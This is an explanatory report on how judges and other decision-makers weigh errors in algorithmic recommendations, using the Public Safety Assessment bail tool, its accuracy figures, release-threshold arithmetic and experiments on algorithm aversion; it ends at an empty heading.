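# How decision-makers judge and accept errors in algorithmic recommendations

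## What counts as an error in a risk score or a bail recommendation

An algorithmic recommendation is advice that a statistical tool, or a set of rules attached to one, produces from recorded facts about a case. Lenders, employers, doctors and judges all receive such advice. Some of it is wrong, and they have to decide whether to tolerate the mistakes, learn from them when to rely on the tool, or reject the tool altogether. Bail decisions in the United States are useful for studying this because the stakes are high and researchers have observed the tools in working courts.

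### A first bail hearing

Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting and book him into jail. He soon comes before a judge, who decides whether he may go home while his case runs, and on what conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes such hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had work and family there, and the prosecutor sometimes said more about the arrest or the criminal record. The judge could accept a signature bond, a signed promise to return with no money down, or could demand cash.

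In many courts the judge also receives the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 past cases. The tool estimates how likely a person is to miss court, to be arrested again, and to be arrested for a violent offense while awaiting trial, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which trains courts to use it. It uses nine factors concerning age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance, and does not use race or gender.

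The points are public, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Say that the man already has a charge pending, has one earlier misdemeanor conviction and missed one court date last year. The tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these points:

| Recorded fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
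| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No violence flag |

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) restricts staff to administrative records and adult history when they score a defendant, and bars them from using anything they learn from an interview. If a defendant started a steady job last month, the judge may hear of it, but it doesn't change his score.

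The PSA produces only scores, which are predictions. Local officials write a matrix that turns the scores into advice, and the matrices differ. In Dane County the advice was a signature bond or a cash bond. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) explains that in Multnomah County, Oregon, the two scores together correspond to one of five levels of monitoring, from none to weekly phone calls with a possible monthly visit, and that judges there do not use the tool to choose between release and detention. The man's scores of 4 and 5 could therefore lead to different advice in different counties. The judge still makes the decision, and in Dane County could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

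### Wrong records and wrong predictions

The most obvious kind of error is a wrong entry. In the scoring manual's example, a person's date of birth makes them 21 in the jail's system and 31 in the state's criminal history, with adult arrests going back ten years. If the shoplifting suspect's records conflicted in this way and 31 were correct, he would lose two points for age and his new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 4. Anyone with the right document can expose such a mistake on the day of the hearing. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) also forbids courts to add up the scores by hand and requires each report to show the result for all nine factors, so the defence can check them.

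A tool can also mispredict when its records are perfect. A false positive is a person the tool flags as likely to commit misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) who would not have done so. A false negative is a person it rates safe to release who then commits misconduct. Neither error exists until someone sets a cutoff score and treats everyone above it as predicted to commit misconduct. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of cutoff a normative matter rather than an empirical one.

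Data from New Mexico show how much depends on the line. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, analysed about 10,900 felony cases from two judicial districts. The share of people who came to court fell steadily from 90 per cent at the lowest missed-court score to 48.5 per cent at the highest. Applying their rates to the number of people at each score gives the approximate errors under three possible lines:

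| Scores treated as "will miss court" | False positives (flagged, but appeared) | False negatives (not flagged, but missed court) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 340 | 2,290 |
| 5 and 6 | 850 | 1,790 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 1,610 | 1,350 |

Every row uses the same tool. Lowering the cutoff score reduces one kind of error but increases the other. About half the people who scored 5 or 6 came to court anyway.

### Why one case cannot refute a probability

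The man's new-arrest score is 5. Among released people with that score, 34 per cent had a new arrest or charge in New Mexico. That estimate is consistent with his being arrested again and with his not being arrested again. As Lovins and Magnuson stress, the PSA places him in a group whose members have failed at a certain rate. Strictly speaking, it does not give a probability for him as an individual.

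A risk estimate can be shown to be wrong only by the outcomes of many cases. The relevant test is calibration, which means that of the people to whom a tool gives a 10 per cent chance of misconduct, about 10 per cent should commit it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

A recommendation differs from a risk score because it names an action. If the advice is "release" and the person commits a burglary the next week, people will call the advice wrong, though it may have been the best available on the day. If a court releases everyone whose risk of committing a new crime is 20 per cent, about one in five will commit one, even if every estimate is exactly right. "Error" can therefore mean a bad outcome or a decision that was bad given what anyone could have known beforehand, and one often occurs without the other.

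### How accurate the tools are

Researchers usually summarise accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on the choice of cutoff score. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court was given a higher score than a randomly chosen person who attended, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

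Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six tools from the literature up to December 2018. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the range of AUCs in that review as 0.64 to 0.73. In two more recent validations of the PSA, the AUCs for missed court and new arrest land in or near that range, while those for the violence flag fall well below it:

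| Outcome | New Mexico (December 2025) | Multnomah County (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 0.713 | 0.633 |
| New arrest | 0.678 | 0.658 |
| New violent arrest (flag) | 0.584 | 0.524 |

The tools rank people correctly about two times in three for missed court and new arrests, compared with one in two for guessing. Researchers judge this level of accuracy differently. Lovins and Magnuson call an AUC of 0.633 "acceptable", while values up to 0.63 are poor under the benchmarks that Severson and colleagues use. Averages also hide lower accuracy in some types of case. In Multnomah County the AUC for missed court was 0.631 in misdemeanor cases but only 0.587 in felony cases, perhaps because felony cases last longer and give people more hearings to miss.

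The violence flag is harder to judge. In Multnomah County, 10.1 per cent of the people it marked had a new violent arrest, against 5.8 per cent of the rest. The flag picks out a riskier group, but about nine in ten of the people in it were false positives. When the county adopted the PSA in June 2023, courts elsewhere had already found the flag unreliable, and local officials left it out of the report that judges see because they did not want to misinform them. The 2026 figures supported that choice. The officials kept the other two outputs, so they neither accepted nor rejected the whole tool.

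Simple accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, would have hidden the problem. When violence is this rare, a tool that never predicts it is right well over 90 per cent of the time.

### Where the release threshold comes from

To say that a recommendation was a mistake, one needs a view of what the two kinds of error cost. Let *p* be the probability that a person commits misconduct if released. Let c_D be the cost of detaining someone who would have complied, and c_R the cost of releasing someone who commits misconduct. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Detention then goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_D. Release goes wrong with probability *p*, and its expected cost is *p* × c_R. Detention is the cheaper choice when

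(1 − *p*) × c_D < *p* × c_R

Adding *p* × c_D to both sides gives c_D < *p* × (c_D + c_R), and so

*p* > c_D / (c_D + c_R)

If a judge thinks a bad release is twice as serious as a needless detention, then c_R = 2c_D and the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. If the judge thinks it is four times as serious, the threshold is one fifth.

In Multnomah County, about 30 per cent of released people with the man's new-arrest score of 5 went back to jail on a new arrest. Counting a needless detention as one unit of harm, the first judge puts the expected harm of release at 0.30 × 2 = 0.60 and that of detention at 0.70, and so prefers release. The second judge puts the expected harm of release at 0.30 × 4 = 1.20, which is more than the 0.70 for detention. If the tool's matrix advises release, the first judge will think the advice is sound and the second will think it is a mistake. They agree on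 every fact about the man, and making the tool more accurate at this score would not settle their disagreement.

The decision also depends on the local rate. At New Mexico's 34 per cent, the first judge's calculation gives 0.68 for release and 0.66 for detention, which narrowly reverses the decision. New Mexico's rate is not quite comparable with the earlier one, because its cases were all felonies and its researchers counted new charges as well as arrests. In Multnomah County, even the highest new-arrest score corresponded to a rate of only 32.4 per cent, so a judge with a threshold of one third would never detain anyone there on that score alone.

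The formula counts no harm from detaining someone who would have offended, although that person may also lose a job or a home. If c_D applies to everyone detained, the threshold becomes c_D/c_R, and the first judge's rises from one third to one half. The formula also uses a single figure for all misconduct, although most people would think a missed hearing less serious than an assault. State laws differ on which misconduct counts. Imai and colleagues cite Arizona and Iowa as states that direct judges to weigh both missed court dates and new crime, and New York as one whose statute covers only missed court dates. Their analysis of preliminary data from Dane County found that the PSA's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a jurisdiction sets c_R, the cost of misconduct, high enough.

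### The errors nobody sees

All of these rates come from people whom a court released. If a released person misses court, a warrant records the failure, but nothing can show that a detained person would have come to every hearing. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for the cases that an earlier decision selected. A court can therefore count its mistaken releases but not its mistaken detentions, and people tend to assign blame for the errors they can see.

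The gap also affects the evidence on the tools. Severson and colleagues excluded people who stayed in custody throughout their case, because nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have appeared. (One of their tables lists only 83.4 per cent of the sample as released, so some of these people may have remained in it.) If judges use private information to hold the most dangerous of the people with a score of 6, the ones they release will do better than the whole group would have done, and the tool will seem to exaggerate the risk. If judges instead detain people based on impressions that predict nothing, such as a sullen manner, this distortion does not arise. Court records alone are not enough to determine which has happened.

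### Trust, reliance and two ways of going wrong

Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a tool, while reliance is how far their decisions follow it. A judge may praise the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) but often override it, or distrust it but follow it because they would have to explain departing from it.

Reliance is also hard to measure because a judge can agree with a tool without having used it. In the Dane County experiment, the last digit of the case number determined whether the judge saw the PSA. Imai and colleagues found that higher scores went with harsher bail decisions whether or not the judge saw them. Much of this agreement presumably arose because the scores were based on criminal records that the judge also saw. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of reliance unless it is compared with what the judge would have decided alone.

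Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Automation bias means following a tool even when other available information shows that it is wrong. An override doesn't prove that a judge is averse to algorithms or free of automation bias. A judge who sets aside a defendant's score because the defendant has a new job may be using good information the tool lacks, or may have been looking for a reason to override it.

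## Theory: what a mistake should teach the person using the tool

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, sets out how much a person should learn about a tool from seeing it make a mistake. The same wrong recommendation can justify carrying on as before or switching the tool off, depending on what else the person knows. Experiments on algorithm aversion can use the rule as a benchmark, because a loss of trust is excessive only if it exceeds what the evidence warrants.

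### One more error in a long record

Suppose a caseworker has seen a tool make 25 recommendations, of which 20 were right. She puts its accuracy at 20/25, or 80 per cent. If the next recommendation is wrong, her estimate falls to 20/26, or 77 per cent. If she is right 65 per cent of the time on her own, and knows nothing special about the next case, she should still follow the tool. Her estimate would drop below her own accuracy only after six errors in a row (20/31, or 64.5 per cent).

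This arithmetic comes from the Beta distribution, a common way to describe uncertainty about a rate. It represents a belief as a count of successes and a count of failures, and each new result adds one to the matching count. If the counts add up to *n* and the current estimate is *m*, an error lowers the estimate by *m*/(*n* + 1) and a success raises it by (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1). For the caseworker, an error lowers the estimate by 3.1 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.8. A person who reacts four times as strongly to a failure as to a success may be reasoning correctly, because failures of a good tool are rarer and carry more information.

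How much an error should lower trust also depends on the person's experience with the tool. A newcomer who has seen four successes in five trials also puts the accuracy at 80 per cent, but one more error lowers that estimate to 67 per cent, and a second lowers it to 57. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses the same distribution to describe people's actual trust in a robot, which tends to stabilise over repeated interactions.

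The selective labels problem prevents judges from keeping such a tally properly. When a judge follows advice to detain, neither count changes, so a tool that recommends detaining far too many people could look excellent to her.

### Errors that point to a fault

Counting treats every error as one more draw from the same pool. Some errors are evidence that the tool isn't working as its designers intended. Suppose that a judge sees a 5 per cent chance that the court has lost its link to a neighbouring county's records. If the link has failed, one risk report in five omits a conviction that the police officer's statement mentions. If the link works, one in a thousand does. The judge then sees such a report. The probability that the link has failed becomes

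(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.91

A new arrest would have been far more alarming to the judge than a missing line in a report, but much weaker evidence that the link had failed. Suppose 10 per cent of people with low scores are arrested again when the link works, and 12 per cent when it has failed. One such arrest raises the probability of a failed link from 5 per cent to 6.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) treats the general case, in which a person divides their belief between two accounts of how a source produces its signals. Each signal changes both their view of the world and their trust in the source. Such a person can follow Bayes' rule and still lose trust abruptly after one very surprising signal, so a sharp reaction to a single error does not by itself show that they are irrational.

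Users also have a reason to generalise more from a machine's error than from a person's. A points-based tool gives the same score to everyone with the same recorded facts, so a flaw in its construction will recur, whereas judges vary from day to day. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) cite research in which Louisiana judges imposed sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. They argue that algorithms in criminal justice fail mainly because people build them badly, and that such faults are easier to diagnose and repair than those of human psychology.

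If they are right, the judge should stop using scores that depend on the neighbouring county's records until someone repairs the link, and keep using the others. A judge who instead trusts every score slightly less will rely too much on the affected scores and too little on the rest.

### Learning where a tool fails

A tool's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each case according to whether the tool's output is correct. The user's mental model of this boundary may be mistaken. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) applies the term to people as well, since they also tend to get certain cases wrong.

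Bansal and colleagues tested whether people can learn an AI system's error boundary from experience. Online workers watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line while an AI system called Marvin advised them on whether each was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, and neither earned nor lost money for overriding Marvin. Accepting advice therefore paid on average only if it was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. Because Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time overall, workers could expect to earn money only by learning when it failed.

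In one condition, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. One worker first learned to override on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before working out that colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's wrong decisions came before round 45. Across all workers, earnings moved closer to the best possible with practice. Teams scored higher when one combination of features described the errors than when two did, and scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless answers, so the results probably overstate how well people do at this task.

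A bail judge has a much harder task than Marvin's users, who learned the result after every choice. The judge waits months for some outcomes and never sees others. The boundary between the tool's successes and failures is also blurred. Bansal and colleagues call a boundary stochastic when no set of features cleanly separates the two, and one cause is randomness in the outcome. People with identical records and scores behave differently, so the judge may have no equivalent of the small circle to find.

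When a tool's mistakes follow a clear pattern, its designers can act on that pattern. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) models a tool that can give either of two recommendations or none. Such a tool could withhold its recommendation from the judge in cases where its advice is poor.

### Two tools with the same accuracy

Suppose a person decides 100 cases and gets 70 right. Tools A and B each get 80 right. A errs only where the person also errs, and B errs only where the person is right.

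| Out of 100 cases | With tool A | With tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Person and tool both right | 70 | 50 |
| Only the tool right | 10 | 30 |
| Only the person right | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |
| **Correct decisions if the person:** | | |
| always follows the tool | 80 | 80 |
| chooses at random when they disagree | 75 | 75 |
| always chooses correctly when they disagree | 80 | 100 |
| always chooses wrongly when they disagree | 70 | 50 |

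*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) describes the same pattern in general terms. A tool has a better best case when its errors complement the person's, but a better worst case when their errors are similar.

Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the person chooses correctly. The number of correct decisions is 70 + 10*q* with A and 50 + 50*q* with B. The person makes more correct decisions with B than with A if *q* is above 50 per cent, but does better than always following B only if *q* is above 60 per cent. With A, the person can make at most 80 correct decisions. Complementarity, which means that a person and a tool together decide better than either does alone, is impossible with A. It is possible with B but not guaranteed.

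B's errors are more useful only if the person can recognise them. This may be easier because the person gets those cases right alone. But the person also disagrees with B in 30 cases where B is right, and has to tell these from the 20 where B is wrong. Researchers have run experiments to test the theory that people assume the cases they find difficult are also difficult for machines. If the theory is right, people may also reject B altogether because it fails on cases they can get right alone.

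*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for complementarity. The person's influence on the decision must increase in the types of case where the algorithm does unusually badly by its own standards compared with the person, and by enough to make up for the difference in their average accuracy. This requires error rates to vary widely between types of case.

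### Why confidence is a poor guide

When a judge and a tool disagree, going with whichever is more confident can fail even if both are perfectly calibrated. In the invented example below, the judge and the tool both give each of 100 defendants either a 90 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of coming to court.

| Judge's estimate | Tool's estimate | Defendants | Came to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 |
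| 90% | 40% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 45 | 20 |

Of the 50 people the judge gave a 90 per cent chance of attending, 45 came, and of the 50 she gave a 40 per cent chance, 20 came. The same holds for the tool. If each predicts attendance whenever the estimate is above 50 per cent, each is right 75 times. In the ten cases where they disagree, the more confident estimate is always the 90 per cent one, and the person doesn't come. Following the more confident estimate therefore gives 70 correct predictions, fewer than either gets alone. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

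Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no prediction will in some situations do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. They don't show that such situations are common. People can avoid them if they know how the parties' errors are related, which usually takes data on past cases where all the parties made a prediction.

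The theorem's one exception is that deferring to a calibrated party who is completely certain is always safe. One party can therefore decide, and the other can step in only to correct obvious errors. For example, a judge could step in when she is certain that a date of birth is wrong, though she can hardly ever be certain that a defendant will come to court.

People can also misjudge advice by overlooking information they share with the tool, such as the criminal record that both the judge and the PSA use. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who overlooks this overlap. A parameter, λ, measures how strongly the tool's error moves with the person's. If λ is below one half, advice always improves the person's estimate on average, but if it is above one half, advice from a tool that isn't accurate enough leaves the person worse off than no advice.

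It is unclear how often real tools meet the conditions for complementarity. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current AI models did not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

### When an override is a justified correction

A judge's best reason to depart from a recommendation is that she has relevant information the tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use *X* for the recorded facts, *U* for relevant facts missing from the records, and ε for noise, meaning irrelevant influences such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), while the judge's is *g*(*X*, *U*, ε). The judge therefore has more information than the tool, but noise can distort her prediction.

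An override on the basis of *U* is a justified correction if four conditions hold:

- the fact is not already reflected in the score;
- among people with the same recorded facts, it goes with more or less misconduct;
- it changes the probability enough to cross the release threshold;
- the judge can observe it reliably.

Suppose a defendant's recorded facts give a 40 per cent chance of misconduct and the tool advises detention. The judge releases defendants whose chance of misconduct is below one third. She then hears that he has just started a steady job. Suppose also that, among people with the same recorded facts, 20 per cent of those who commit misconduct have a new job, compared with 30 per cent of those who comply. The odds of misconduct fall from 40:60 to (40 × 20):(60 × 30), or 4:9, which is a probability of 31 per cent. This is below the judge's threshold, so she is justified in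 overriding the tool.

The same news would not be enough if the recorded facts gave a probability of 50 per cent, because the probability would fall only to 40 per cent. The news would also not be enough if defence lawyers often exaggerated. If judges heard of a new job for 27 per cent of those who commit misconduct and 30 per cent of those who comply, the original probability of 40 per cent would fall only to 37.5 per cent.

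Judges who have access to *U* may use it badly or not at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants.

A judge can override a tool without having private information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that she may agree with the tool about who is riskier but want to release more or fewer people. If the tool released the same share of defendants as she did, the misconduct rate among those released would then be the same. If the rates differ, the judge must be ranking defendants differently. She may be using private information, giving recorded facts a different weight, or responding to noise. Weighting the facts differently could be an improvement because many pretrial tools are deliberately simple. Researchers can use court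 records to estimate whether overrides improve decisions on average.

A single outcome cannot show that a risk score was wrong or that overriding it was sound. A judge who detains people the tool would release never sees how they would have behaved if released, and so can go on believing in a warning sign that predicts nothing.

### What each account predicts after an error

Some explanations of how people respond to errors have little to do with accuracy. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a setting in which only highly skilled workers ever have good reason to override an algorithm. Following the algorithm can then make a worker look unskilled, which gives even workers who should follow it a reason not to. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) considers decision-makers whose preferences change with the recommendation, for example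 because departing from it has a downside.

| Account | Expected behaviour after the tool errs |
|---|---|
| Counting successes and failures | Trust falls slightly, and less in experienced users. Reliance stays the same until the tool seems less accurate than the user. |
| Detecting a fault | Reliance collapses in the affected cases and recovers after a repair. |
| Learning the error boundary | Overrides increase in similar cases only. |
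| Using private information | Overrides depend on what the user knows about the next case, and hardly at all on the last error. |
| Protecting a reputation | Overrides depend on whether others can see them and judge the user's skill. |
| Avoiding the cost of departing from advice | Reliance may continue even when trust has fallen. |
| Algorithm aversion | Reliance falls further than it would after the same error by a person, even if the tool remains the more accurate. |

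Several of these accounts can explain the same behaviour. People who abandon a tool after one mistake may be averse to algorithms, may have seen too few cases to form a firm view, or may suspect a hidden fault. An experiment can separate these explanations by showing participants a long record of the tool's performance and comparing their reactions with those of people who see a human adviser make the same mistakes.

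## Experiments on whether people hold errors against algorithms more than against people

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from the title of a paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), which reported five experiments. Participants watched a statistical model, a person or both make a series of forecasts, then bet money on either the model or the person. Some participants saw only the model's mistakes and others saw only the person's, so the researchers could compare how much each set of mistakes discouraged people from relying on the forecaster that made them.

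### Betting on a person or a model

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business-school admissions officers. They read facts about a past student, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated the student's percentile rank among classmates. The researchers had built a model from the same data and told participants that it was sophisticated and that "thoughtful analysts" had put it together.

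Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true answers. A third made its own forecasts and saw the model's next to them, and a control group had no practice round. Everyone then made a single choice between using their own estimates or the model's to determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each estimate within 5 percentiles of the truth. Nobody received feedback during these ten estimates.

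In two later experiments, online workers did an easier task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. Another experiment repeated the student task with 354 new participants, who chose between the model and a stranger from the first experiment.

In all four experiments, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly reduce betting on the human. In a review of the paper, Kluver reports that roughly 60 to 70 per cent of people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 20 to 40 per cent of those who had. The fall was smaller in the airline task. The table compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model. The figures in its last column are approximate because they are calculated from the published significance tests.

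| Task and human alternative | Human's average error compared with the model's | Saw the model do better in practice | Fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 15% larger | 61 of 90 | 40 points |
| Students, a stranger's forecasts | 15% larger | 60 of 89 | 24 points |
| Airline passengers, own forecasts | 97% larger | 92 of 99 | 13 points |
| Airline passengers, own forecasts (larger repeat) | 90% larger | 232 of 257 | 15 points |

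Aversion was weakest where the model's advantage was easiest to see. In the student task, about a third of those who saw both forecasters did not see the model do better over the 15 rounds, so their doubts had some basis. But their experience does not explain the whole effect, which remained statistically significant in three of the four experiments (all but the smaller airline one) when Dietvorst and colleagues left these people out.

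In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own, so choosing their own was a mistake that would have cost them about 40 cents. The researchers ran the larger airline experiment, with 1,036 people, because some similar studies before the first airline experiment had given weaker results.

In the remaining experiment, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, but the way they earned their bonus varied. People paid for coming within 20 percentiles of the correct answer, an easier target, chose the model less often than the others. They were more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgement.

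### What people learned from the mistakes

Under Bayes' rule, participants who watched the model perform were right to lower their opinion of it. In the first experiment, the control group guessed that 47 per cent of the model's estimates would land within 5 percentiles of the truth. The average bonus implies that only about 18 per cent did. People who had watched the model guessed 28 per cent, which was closer but still too high.

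Participants also overrated themselves. The control group expected 37 per cent of their own estimates to hit the target, and people who had practised expected 27 per cent, when the true figure was about 14. People who had seen both the model's estimates and their own expected 37 per cent of the model's to hit the target and 32 per cent of their own. Although this group rated the model higher on average, most of them bet on themselves. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so a model apparently has to seem better than a person before people will choose it.

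The confidence ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, show how much each kind of experience mattered. Each cell gives the control group's average, then the average for the group that saw only the forecaster in question.

| Task and human alternative | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|
| Students, own forecasts | 3.04 → 2.49 | 2.70 → 2.47 |
| Students, a stranger's forecasts | 3.30 → 2.86 | 3.11 → 2.79 |
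| Airline passengers, own forecasts | 3.40 → 3.34 | 2.85 → 2.90 |
| Airline passengers, own forecasts (larger repeat) | 3.75 → 3.34 | 2.92 → 2.78 |

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans after seeing them make the same mistake. The evidence is weaker when the human is a stranger. People's confidence in a stranger fell by 0.32 points after they saw the stranger err, not much less than the 0.44-point fall for the model. When people judged themselves on the same task, their confidence fell by 0.23 points in themselves and 0.55 in the model. Leniency towards oneself may explain part of the difference, and it matters in court because a judge usually weighs a tool's advice against her own view.

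Participants in every group rated the model as more likely than the human to get an answer exactly right. This contradicts one possible explanation, that people hope for a perfect forecast and think only a human could produce one. But participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) examined this belief in seven pre-registered studies and found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes.

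If people improve and tools do not, a person's past errors are a weaker guide to future errors than a tool's are. That could not justify the choices in the betting experiments, because nobody could learn without feedback during the paid rounds. It is a better reason to hold errors against the PSA, whose points stay the same until someone revises them, although the selective labels problem limits what judges can learn from experience.

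### Letting people adjust the forecast

Participants in the betting experiments had to make an all-or-nothing choice, which judges do not face. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three more studies, in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

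This suggests that judges may be more willing to keep using a tool that errs if they can override it. Adjusting a model's forecasts can make them less accurate when the person is the weaker forecaster, as in the earlier student task, where people's own forecasts had a correlation of only 0.16 with the outcomes, compared with 0.53 for the model's. Limiting the size of each adjustment limits this harm. Bail decisions offer less of this protection because an override can replace "release" with "detain".

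### The same error from a machine and from a person

In the betting experiments, the model and the human made different errors. Other researchers have kept the error the same and changed only its source. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol (2017) in which participants made 14 forecasts about hospital operations, such as how long surgery would take. Some received advice from a computer and others from a person. The advice was good until the sixth round, when everyone received the same bad advice. People then reduced their reliance on the computer's advice more than on the person's. Because the human advice came from a stranger, participants' regard for their own judgment cannot explain the difference.

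Renier and colleagues studied a wider range of reactions. They recruited 880 people online and analysed the answers of the 709 who passed their checks. Each participant read a story in which either a human or an algorithm wrongly rejected a man named John for a job or a mortgage, then rated their reactions on scales of 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Algorithm erred | Human erred |
|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
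| Negative feelings about its consequences | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Blame | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Accountability | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Improve the algorithm / train the human | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Stop using the algorithm / fire the human | 3.38 | 2.44 |

People found the error less acceptable and forgave it less when an algorithm made it than when a person did, but they also blamed the algorithm less. The differences in acceptance and negative feelings were small. Whether the decision-maker was human explained about 2 per cent of the variation in acceptance and 1 per cent in negative feelings, compared with 11 per cent in accountability.

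The largest gap in the table, between dropping an algorithm and firing a person, is hard to interpret. Firing someone takes away their livelihood, so people may hesitate to do it even if they think the person and the algorithm are equally unreliable. Participants were also no more likely to say they would leave the company when its algorithm had made the error than when a person had.

A common explanation for such reactions is that people expect machines to be perfect and feel let down when they are not. Renier and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that the algorithm usually performed better than humans and others that it performed equally well. If high expectations caused the harsh reactions, the first group should have been less forgiving of the error, but the two groups did not differ significantly in acceptance or negative feelings. This result does not support the explanation,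 although one sentence in a story may be too little to change what people expect of machines.

### Identical loan predictions, some of them biased

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) at the University of Toronto tested whether people judge the same predictions differently when they come from a machine. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, they asked 179 online workers to evaluate predictions about ten loan applicants, eight of whom had repaid. About half the participants read that a statistical model had made the predictions, and the rest read that a credit analyst had.

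All participants saw the same ten applicants in random order and the same number of errors, four. In each error, the assessor flagged someone as likely to default who had repaid, the equivalent of a false positive in bail. The errors affected two men and two women in the unbiased version, and all four women who had repaid in the biased version.

Participants rated the model and the analyst about equally before the first error. Ratings of both then dropped, and the model's ended up lower, by 0.40 standard deviations for accuracy, 0.34 for fairness and 0.35 for willingness to trust the assessor with real loans. After all ten applicants, the gap was widest, at 0.53 standard deviations, on whether the participant's own bank should adopt the assessor.

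Participants' written comments followed the same pattern. Among the comments the researchers could classify, 24 per cent of those about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 9 per cent of those about the analyst. A quarter of the comments about the analyst were positive, compared with 6 per cent of those about the model. Two participants in the biased version called the analyst fair, although the analyst had flagged every woman as likely to default.

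Mok and colleagues also report that bias widened the gap. In the biased version, the first error lowered the model's ratings by more than the analyst's on all four questions, by between 0.43 and 0.85 standard deviations. In the unbiased version, the differences were not significant. This result calls for caution because each version had only about 45 people per assessor, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected in the unbiased one. Also, participants who had seen only one error could hardly have known that the later ones would all affect women.

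Judging a model more harshly than a person could be partly sensible, since a model's flaw recurs in every similar case. That is a reason not to adopt the model, but it does not explain why people rated its predictions as less accurate than identical ones from a person. The study also measured trust but not reliance, because participants did not have to decide whether to follow the model.

### Advice from a source nobody has seen err

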